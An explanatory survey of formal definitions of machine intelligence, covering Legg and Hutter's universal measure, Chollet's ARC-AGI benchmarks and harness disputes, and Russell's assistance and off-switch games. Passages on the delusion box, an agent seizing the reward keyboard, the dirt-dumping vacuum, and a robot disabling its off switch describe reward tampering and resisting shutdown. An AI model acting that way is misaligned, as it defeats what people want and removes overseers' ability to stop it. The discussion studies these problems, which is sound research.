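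- For any given AIXI there is a measure that rates it close to 0 and other agents close to 1. The tester looks up AIXI's first action and gives nearly all the weight to an environment that pays nothing for ever after that action and full reward for ever after any other.
- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", comes as close as we like to the top score on some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". This contradicts the 2007 paper, which lists objectivity among the measure's virtues.

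Leike and Hutter say we should call these rigged reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Allowing only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine would require somebody to choose the standard, and would still let in some rigged machines. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the translators needn't be much longer than a description of the standard machine and of the policy to be favoured, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

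Symmetry is a more promising requirement. One version requires an agent that acts at random to score exactly 1/2. The dogmatic machine fails this test, because a random agent soon disobeys and earns nothing more. But suppose there are two actions, A and B, and a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment where starting with A earns full reward forever and starting with B earns none. A random agent starts with A half the time, so this rigged machine can pass. A stronger condition would exclude it by requiring equal weight for the same environment with A and B swapped. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry conditions as candidates for what makes a reference machine desirable, but concedes that such properties are elusive.

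The rigged cases show what is possible, but an ordinary machine might give different results. A crude learner would plausibly still score higher than a random agent on most reasonable machines. The measure is much less useful for close comparisons, because switching between two reasonable machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, even if the translator between them is only 10 bits long.

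### Bennett's objection

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls the measure "highly subjective" for a broader reason. What software $f_1$ achieves depends on the hardware $f_2$ that runs it and the world $f_3$ in which people judge the result, so success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. Changing $f_2$ can turn success into failure, so claims about success based on $f_1$ alone are pointless. Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who thought the pineal gland connected the mind to the body. Bennett says AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

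He adds that the choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal. This goes slightly beyond what Leike and Hutter prove. They show that the choice can make any policy exactly optimal if reward stops counting after a fixed number of steps. Without that cut-off, they show only that it can bring any computable policy as close to optimal as we like.

Legg and Hutter's definition partly answers Bennett's objection. Their agent is whatever turns histories into actions, and they say it could even be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. A tester can therefore treat the software and its hardware as one agent and score them together. Bennett's objection works better against the claim that AIXI is the best possible mind, because AIXI is software without a body. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues against that claim at greater length. But the weights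 still depend on the reference machine, and scoring the whole system doesn't make the choice of that machine less arbitrary.

Bennett proposes a definition without the weights, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and others too. This definition needs no reference machine, but it often leaves two systems unranked. In the example with two environments, the agent that always chooses A and the agent that always chooses B each succeed where the other fails, so neither is more adaptable, and ranking them requires deciding how much each task matters.

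He also doubts that the simplest hypothesis is the best guide to new cases, and prefers the one that constrains behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic, this rule generalized 110% to 500% better than choosing the simplest hypothesis. Binary arithmetic is a narrow test, but the result is some evidence that Occam's razor, as Legg and Hutter formalize it, isn't the only reasonable way to set the weights.

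### Agents that alter their own reward

Legg and Hutter also note that the framework "would become meaningless" if an agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and sets the reward. For simplicity, they made this system part of the environment.

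In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent like AIXI would do if it could interfere. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Everything the agent perceives passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. They consider four kinds of agent:

- A reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step.
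- An agent with a goal defined by what it observes has the box produce the observations that count as success, if that is quicker than achieving the goal.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations has the box show it something easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone for the most part, since it can learn nothing about the world from signals it wrote itself.

The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If it expects an average reward of $\bar{r}$ without the box, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2 - \bar{r})$. This threshold is two thirds for an average reward of 0.5 and about 91% for 0.9. It rises because an agent that expects more reward without the box has more to lose if the box doesn't exist.

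Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's own code. The reward-seeking agent can get full reward from the box as long as its code survives, so under certain conditions its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems, and the agents they study, like AIXI, can't be built.

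An agent might also interfere with its reward in ways that are less obviously cheating than the delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that receives a large reward when something about the world satisfies people, and must work out what that something is. Suppose a mail sorter's supervisor types in a 1 after each correct delivery. The sorter's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that correct delivery is what counts and that the number arriving from the keyboard is what counts. More correct deliveries can't show which is right, because each is followed by a 1. Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, which gives the agent a reason to take control of the keyboard. Their argument depends on a few assumptions and concerns an advanced agent that plans in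 an unknown environment. They also discuss remedies, such as agents that plan only a short way ahead or that imitate people, and raise concerns about each.

Whether this is a fault of the measure depends on what the rewards are for. Ring and Orseau point out that a world with a delusion box in it is formally an environment like any other. $\Upsilon$ counts whatever reward reaches the agent, so an agent that takes over the reward signal gets a higher score. If the environments are abstract games and nobody intended anything by the rewards, the agent has found the policy that earns the most reward, and this is no more a fault than a chess player winning with an unexpected move.

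The fault appears when the reward stands for something a person wants, such as letters in the right bins, because an agent can then raise its $\Upsilon$ score through behaviour that defeats the purpose. A tester could fix this by recording the reward before the agent can change it, which Legg and Hutter's separate goal system would allow. This is easy in a simulation, but in a sorting office the goal system is itself a person or a device that the machine might be able to influence.

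Even if the measure were repaired, AIXI would still maximize the reward it perceives, whatever the tester recorded. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that an agent instead assign utility to the state of the world according to its own model. Such an agent would have no reason to fake its observations, because fake observations don't put letters in the right bins. But it would need an accurate model, and the same paper gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The agent would also score lower than AIXI on the original measure wherever tampering increases reward, because it would leave that reward uncollected. A designer who used $\Upsilon$ as a target would therefore have a reason to prefer the agent that tampers.

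### Whether the definition should mention resources

Several definitions of intelligence include limited resources. Ray Kurzweil described intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every real agent is subject to them and the definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

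The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by resources. The claim that limits are superfluous is less convincing, because the formula leaves some of them out. The agent and the environment take turns, with no limit on how long the agent takes, so a program that needed a million years for each move would score the same as one that made the same moves in a second. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter loses points if it is still computing when the next letter arrives. Legg and Hutter could get the same effect by giving each cycle a fixed length and counting "no action yet" as an action, but that would make time limits part of the set-up.

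Wang's definition also captures a distinction that an absolute score misses. A table with a stored answer for every situation could score as highly as an agent that works out its answers, but many people would call only the agent intelligent. Legg and Hutter say they don't care about this difference, because what matters to them is how well something works. They do care about how efficiently an agent learns, because one that needs little experience starts collecting rewards sooner. They also consider maximizing intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but not part of the definition.

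A practical test based on the definition has to take computing resources into account. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Legg and Hutter suggest replacing it with a measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure, devised by Leonid Levin, in his C-Test, which asks people to continue sequences of letters. For example, a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has complexity 14 and continues with d. Legg and Hutter considered the results for people intuitively reasonable and, as of 2007, knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. They criticized the C-Test because the people taking it only predict what comes next and never act to affect it.

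## Skill-acquisition efficiency: success as learning new tasks from little

Legg and Hutter accepted that a table of stored answers could score as highly as an agent that works out its answers. Chollet credits the agent with intelligence but treats the table's score as evidence only of its designers' intelligence.

### How experimenters buy skill

Chollet objects that in ordinary AI testing, experimenters can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they want by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying more training data, which he calls experience. A high score is then weak evidence of how well the system would handle anything else.

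The difference between skill and intelligence is easy to miss because skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The inference fails for a chess program whose programmers worked out how to play and wrote the method down. Chollet says observers who credit the program with intelligence confuse a process with its product.

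The writer Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever a computer mastered something like draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, though many people believe they keep changing their standard. In his view, a task can demonstrate a machine's intelligence only if it is a "meta-task" that consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks.

He has no objection to measuring skill when skill is all anyone wants. A post office that will only sort one kind of letter should judge its sorting machine by counting correct deliveries. That count is a poor guide if the post office also expects the machine to handle envelopes its designers didn't anticipate, or wants to use it for parcels next year.

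### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far it has to generalize. In his set-up, the learner trains on a task and produces a "skill program", which the tester then scores on new situations. With some subscripts left out, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \mathit{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C \in \mathit{Cur}_T} P_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

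- The scope is the set of tasks over which the tester wants to measure intelligence, and Avg is the average over those tasks.
- $T$ is a task. It consists of a source of situations and a scoring function that rates the responses.
- $\theta_T$ is the skill threshold, the score that counts as good enough at task $T$.
- $\omega_T$ is a weight. Multiplied by the threshold, it expresses how much the tester values reaching that level of skill.
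- $C$ is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback that the learner meets in training. $\mathit{Cur}_T$ contains the curricula that bring this learner up to the threshold, and $P_C$ is the probability of each.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalization difficulty. It is the share of the solution that the learner could not get from its starting knowledge together with the simplest program that handles the training material perfectly.
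- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner contained before training.
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience, the relevant new information that the learner receives in training, also as a share of the solution. Noise and facts the learner already knows don't count.

The "solution" is the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold. Chollet measures its length in bits, using the same notion of complexity that Legg and Hutter apply to environments, so built-in knowledge and practice can be compared on one scale.

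Three imaginary sorting machines illustrate how the fraction works. They have to read postcodes in a script new to the post office, and all three end up reading 95% correctly. The shortest program that achieves this accuracy is 1,000 bits long. The example assumes that built-in knowledge and training data don't overlap, and that the simplest program fitting the data captures everything useful in it.

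| Learner | Bits built in | Bits from training | Bits left to generalize | $GD/(P + E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | 300 | 600 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| Drilled | 100 | 700 | 200 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| Preloaded | 700 | 100 | 200 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

These machines do equally well on a test of skill, but the quick learner's efficiency score is six times that of the other two. Extra training data lowers the drilled machine's score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by leaving less to generalize. It makes no difference to the score whether the experimenter supplied the skill through data or built-in knowledge, and a machine with the whole solution built in would score 0.

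### Whose objective it is

The criterion measures how far a learner gets beyond what it knew and what it was shown. Each task comes with its own scoring function, and the tester chooses the tasks, thresholds and weights. These stay fixed during a task, but the next task may reward something different, so the learner doesn't need a lasting goal. The formula doesn't require the learner to represent a goal even within a task, although in practice it has to respond to some sign of what counts as success.

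Chollet doesn't want the scope to be arbitrary, so under his criterion human abilities determine which tasks count, and the tester decides how much weight each one gets. He set out to measure "human-like general intelligence", and ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Legg and Hutter instead weighted environments by the length of a program, without reference to anyone's interests.

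The weights therefore bring the tester's values into the score. Suppose one learner scores 2 for chess and 1 for first aid before weighting, and another scores 1 and 2. With equal weights they tie. If the tester gives first aid three times the weight of chess, the second learner wins by 7 to 5.

This is still far from prescribing what the machine should do. The weight on first aid reflects how much it matters that a machine can learn first aid, and the second learner ranks first even if it never bandages anyone. The definition makes efficiency the measure of success but doesn't set the value of each task.

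The freedom to choose tasks also weakens this criterion less than the freedom to choose a utility function weakened perfect rationality. A sorter that drops every letter into bin 3 is perfectly rational under a utility function invented to suit it, but it scores 0 under Chollet's formula whatever the task. If the task is to put letters in bin 3, the sorter contained the solution from the start and has nothing left to generalize. On any other task, it never reaches the threshold. The criterion therefore excludes machines that don't learn, without anyone first having to say what is valuable.

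### From the formula to puzzles

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because no program can find the shortest solution to every task. With his paper, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The puzzles apply the definition indirectly, by keeping priors and experience small and then measuring skill.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. To limit experience, each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples. To limit priors, the rules draw only on "Core Knowledge", the notions that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that shapes have symmetries.

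The first competition, in 2020, had 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, a clear case of skill that comes from built-in knowledge, or priors. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, most approaches did poorly on the puzzles for five years. In 2024 the best competition entries passed 50% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they reply, then made progress where larger models without such reasoning had not.

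Systems can now learn to solve many of these puzzles with little computing power. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The same approach solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025 whose puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. Chollet's argument would lead us to expect a large drop like this between similar-looking sets of puzzles when a skill comes from training data or built-in knowledge.

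Competitors took less time to beat ARC-AGI-2. The winning team in the 2025 competition scored 24%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a different kind of test, released in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small computer games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and nothing moves until the player acts. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell.

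ARC Prize gives every model the same prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the rest of the prompt, ARC Prize explains that the model must reply with an action, that the last action in its reply takes effect, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. It doesn't tell the model what counts as winning or that the number of actions affects the score. The player has to discover the rules and the win condition by trying things, starting with an easy first level.

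The model therefore receives an objective with almost no content. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and writes that the player must decide what to aim for from cues in the game and its own "intrinsic drive". But each game's designer has already set the win condition, and a player whose drive led it to make attractive patterns would score nothing. The games test something closer to guessing the designer's goal and adopting it until the game ends. ARC-AGI-3 thus requires the model to pursue an objective, though a temporary one, which Chollet's formula did not require.

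Scoring depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level at roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. The score for a level is the baseline divided by the player's own count, squared, and capped at 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25% and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1/15 to 5/15 in a five-level game. A player's score for a game cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels they finish.

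Under these rules, efficiency can count for more than finishing the game. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A player who finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Anyone who mainly wanted a machine that completes the task would rank the second player higher.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game. A model may reason for any length of time between moves, so the count measures experience and leaves out computation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency and expresses the hope that this measure will allow the first formal comparison between people and machines. Action efficiency is equivalent to learning efficiency only for learning during the game, because the count excludes everything a model learned beforehand.

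### From half a percent to a hundred

Humans can solve all of the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the rules in the April 2026 revision of the paper. Under the original rules, which compared models with the second-best human, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 on 0.25%. Scores this low are weak evidence of which model was better, but the change of order shows that the ranking can depend on the scoring function, which the tester supplies.

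Six months later, in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model played the same games for both scores, but in different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

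The table shows how scores have moved since release. The figures in the last column come from settings that preserve reasoning.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
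| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The evidence for the last three rows is weaker. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one figure per model without naming the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score, so the other high figures probably come from the same kind of setting. The Standard scores for these three models come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

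### Two harnesses, two verdicts

The dispute over harnesses began when GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from whatever it had written down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

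ARC Prize had reasons to distrust harnesses. It had hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, then tested them on others. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one designed at Duke University. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness of this kind contains its designers' understanding of particular games, so adding it to a model is another way to increase skill through priors.

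OpenAI's settings contain no advice about games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted the distinction between general-purpose settings and harnesses made for the benchmark. He ruled out such harnesses but called general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. He admitted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons harder, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

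ARC Prize now publishes both scores because each suits a different comparison. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, so its score is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its makers designed for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move and had only written notes would need many more moves too.

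Scores from the adapter and the Standard harness aren't meaningfully comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had published itself, set Astra's 99.9% in the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. It also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

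The definition doesn't determine which score is correct, because it applies to a "system" without specifying where the system ends. Astra learns these games about as efficiently as people do if the system includes the memory, but less efficiently if the system is only the model, largely because the model keeps losing what it has learned. Bennett's objection to universal intelligence, that software has no performance apart from the machine that runs it, also applies here.

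### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

By the paper's standard, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency, averaged across private games it has never seen. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

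ARC Prize nevertheless says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not be proof of it. The games have a narrow format, they respond the same way every time, and each has a definite goal, whereas much of what people learn to do is open-ended. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to be able to acquire *any* skill a human can, and 55 small games cover only a few of those skills.

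A sceptic may suspect that the goalposts are moving again, and *ARC-AGI-3* does call the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". In 2019 Chollet could reply that critics were right to be unimpressed by chess and other single tasks, but ARC-AGI-3 is his own attempt at the meta-task that was supposed to be different. He can still reply that the range of tasks is too narrow. This is reasonable, since the definition always referred to a broad scope, but it would be more convincing if ARC Prize specified in advance how broad a range is enough.

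The result refuted ARC Prize's prediction that machines would keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, which counts against the idea that the models win by trying everything.

### Priors that nobody can measure

The formula divides by priors, but nobody knows how much of the solution to an ARC puzzle a large language model already contains. ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older puzzles, using a prompt that represented colours as numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included plenty of ARC data.

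Chollet controls priors where he can't measure them. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they avoid resemblances to existing games. They also compare the games with one another, and treat two as too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

These precautions work well for comparing people who come without preparation, but less well for a model whose developer may have trained it on thousands of similar games. Such a model would need few actions because it had done most of its learning beforehand, like the drilled machine in the postcode example, and ARC-AGI-3 would score it as if it were the machine that learns quickly. A low action count is therefore evidence of efficient learning only to the extent that the games are new to the model.

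The benchmark's score also leaves out the cost of running the system. Astra's 62.7% cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time and energy as separate from his main formula, so this expense doesn't contradict the score, but "as efficient as a human" refers to only one of several resources.

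### What the skill is for

By this criterion, a machine that learns forgery from two examples is as intelligent as one that learns to read postcodes from two examples. A tester who dislikes forgery can leave it out of the scope or give it no weight, but the machine will be just as good at learning it. The tester also can't tell from the score which skills the machine will go on to use.

This isn't a very damaging criticism of a definition. We call clever criminals clever, and a measure that scored them lower for their morals would be measuring something else. The criticism matters more because Chollet also offers his definition as a "North Star" for the field. A field that fully met this standard would have machines that could learn any task people can, but it would still have to find out how to get them to do what people want.

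### The benchmark as a target

Chollet warned in 2019 that people who optimize a single measure take shortcuts in everything that measure leaves out. Competitors on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, often win with models that are too specialized to use on the real problem behind the contest. This problem is related to reward hacking, in which a machine scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, but here the developers are chasing the score.

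*ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could do this with the earlier puzzles, even without access to the hidden ones. They ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check its answers automatically, train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, little in the hidden set is unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both earlier versions, deliberately or not.

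There are some signs of it with the games as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

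ARC Prize tries to protect its test by keeping most of the games secret, making them differ from the public ones and releasing new versions. Secrecy prevents memorization but not practice on similar games, and newer versions stay difficult for less time. The first version lasted about five years before anyone made much progress, while scores on the third rose from under 1% to 99.9% in six months. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth for early 2027 to test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

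## Beneficial machines: success as achieving human objectives

A machine that learned new skills as efficiently as a person does would meet Chollet's criterion, even if it used them in ways nobody wanted. Stuart Russell measures a machine's success by what people want. He arrived at this criterion by criticizing perfect rationality as a definition of machine intelligence.

### Russell's argument against the standard model

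The argument has four steps:

1. A person is intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives.
2. AI researchers applied this definition to machines. Since a machine has no objectives to begin with, its designers supply them and the machine does the rest.
3. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines are not. The objectives that matter belong to us.
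4. Outside artificial settings such as board games, people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly.

Russell concludes that it isn't rational to deploy a machine that pursues a fixed objective when there is a significant chance that this objective differs from ours. A more capable machine makes the problem worse because it is better at achieving the objective its designers specified.

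King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a similar example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a designer who wants a clean floor rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for the act of cleaning up dirt, the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

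Russell accepts that the standard model works when people can specify every relevant objective within the machine's scope of action, but he regards this as an extreme special case. A program that recommends medical treatments falls outside it, because the choice depends on the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows them at the start. The argument is therefore stronger for machines that can affect more. A post office may know exactly what it wants from a mail sorter, and a sorter that can only drop letters into bins can do little damage to anything its score leaves out.

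The argument can't settle whether researchers built AI on this definition or how much harm misstated objectives have done, because both are questions of evidence.

### From "their" objectives to "our" objectives

According to the course slides *Stuart Russell*, Russell calls machines "beneficial" to the extent that we can expect what they do to achieve "our objectives". His definition changes two words of the old one, which had "intelligent" instead of "beneficial" and "their" instead of "our".

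Russell calls the old notion "unary", because it concerns only a machine and the objective it has been given, and the new one "binary", because it concerns a machine and the people it serves. A tester can't apply the new criterion to a machine alone, because the same household robot might benefit someone who hates cooking and annoy someone who enjoys it.

A beneficial machine must still be competent, because one that understood exactly what people wanted but could do nothing about it would achieve none of their objectives. But Russell asks how much good we can expect from a machine rather than how intelligent it is, so a simple machine that reliably does one useful thing can be more beneficial than a brilliant one that pursues the wrong goal.

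In his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, he turned the definition into three principles for designers. As the podcast 80,000 Hours summarizes them:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. Preferences rank entire futures, including uncertain ones. Behaviour includes choices, requests, commands, inaction, and the objects and institutions that people have made.

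Russell's first principle requires more than the definition does, because it requires the machine to pursue an objective. A kettle can help achieve people's objectives without having one of its own.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made these ideas precise in a two-player game with a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but researchers now usually call it an assistance game.

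At the start, chance draws an initial state of the world and a parameter $\theta$, which stands for whatever the robot doesn't know about the human's preferences. The human sees $\theta$. The robot knows only how probable each value of $\theta$ was. At each step, both players see the state $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and see what the other chose. Both then receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, although the robot can't observe how large it is. The best pair of policies maximizes

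$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The value of $\theta$ stays the same throughout.

The game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using this method alone. The first is that a robot could adopt the person's goal as its own. If a robot infers from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, it should try to get coffee for them, not for itself, so the game gives the robot the same payoff as the human. The second is that the method assumes the person pursues the reward as efficiently as possible, which leaves out the possibility that the person is teaching the robot.

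"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example of why a person might teach a robot what she values. The human makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts by treating every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. If the human considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to choose this way would learn only that she prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1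 on the robot's.

They also tested teaching on a simulated robot moving around a grid. A demonstrator steered the robot for the first half of each game, and the robot then acted alone on what it had inferred. Over 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than demonstrations that just collected the most reward. But the demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would teach.

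### The off switch

A machine that treats fetching coffee as its whole objective has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because, as Russell likes to say, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

In the off-switch game, a robot with a plan can carry it out without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The plan is worth $U$ to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

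Suppose that, as far as the robot knows, $U$ is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60.

- Acting at once is worth the average of that range, which is 10.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly allows the plan when $U$ is positive. This happens 60% of the time, and the plan is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting is worth 8 more than acting, because it lets the human stop the plan in the other 40% of cases, where it would have left her 20 worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. This holds for the same reason that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

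The robot waits because the human's decision depends on $U$. If instead a random power cut stopped the plan half the time, waiting for it would be worth only 5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting, because a perfect human would allow the plan anyway. If she might mistakenly stop the plan, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

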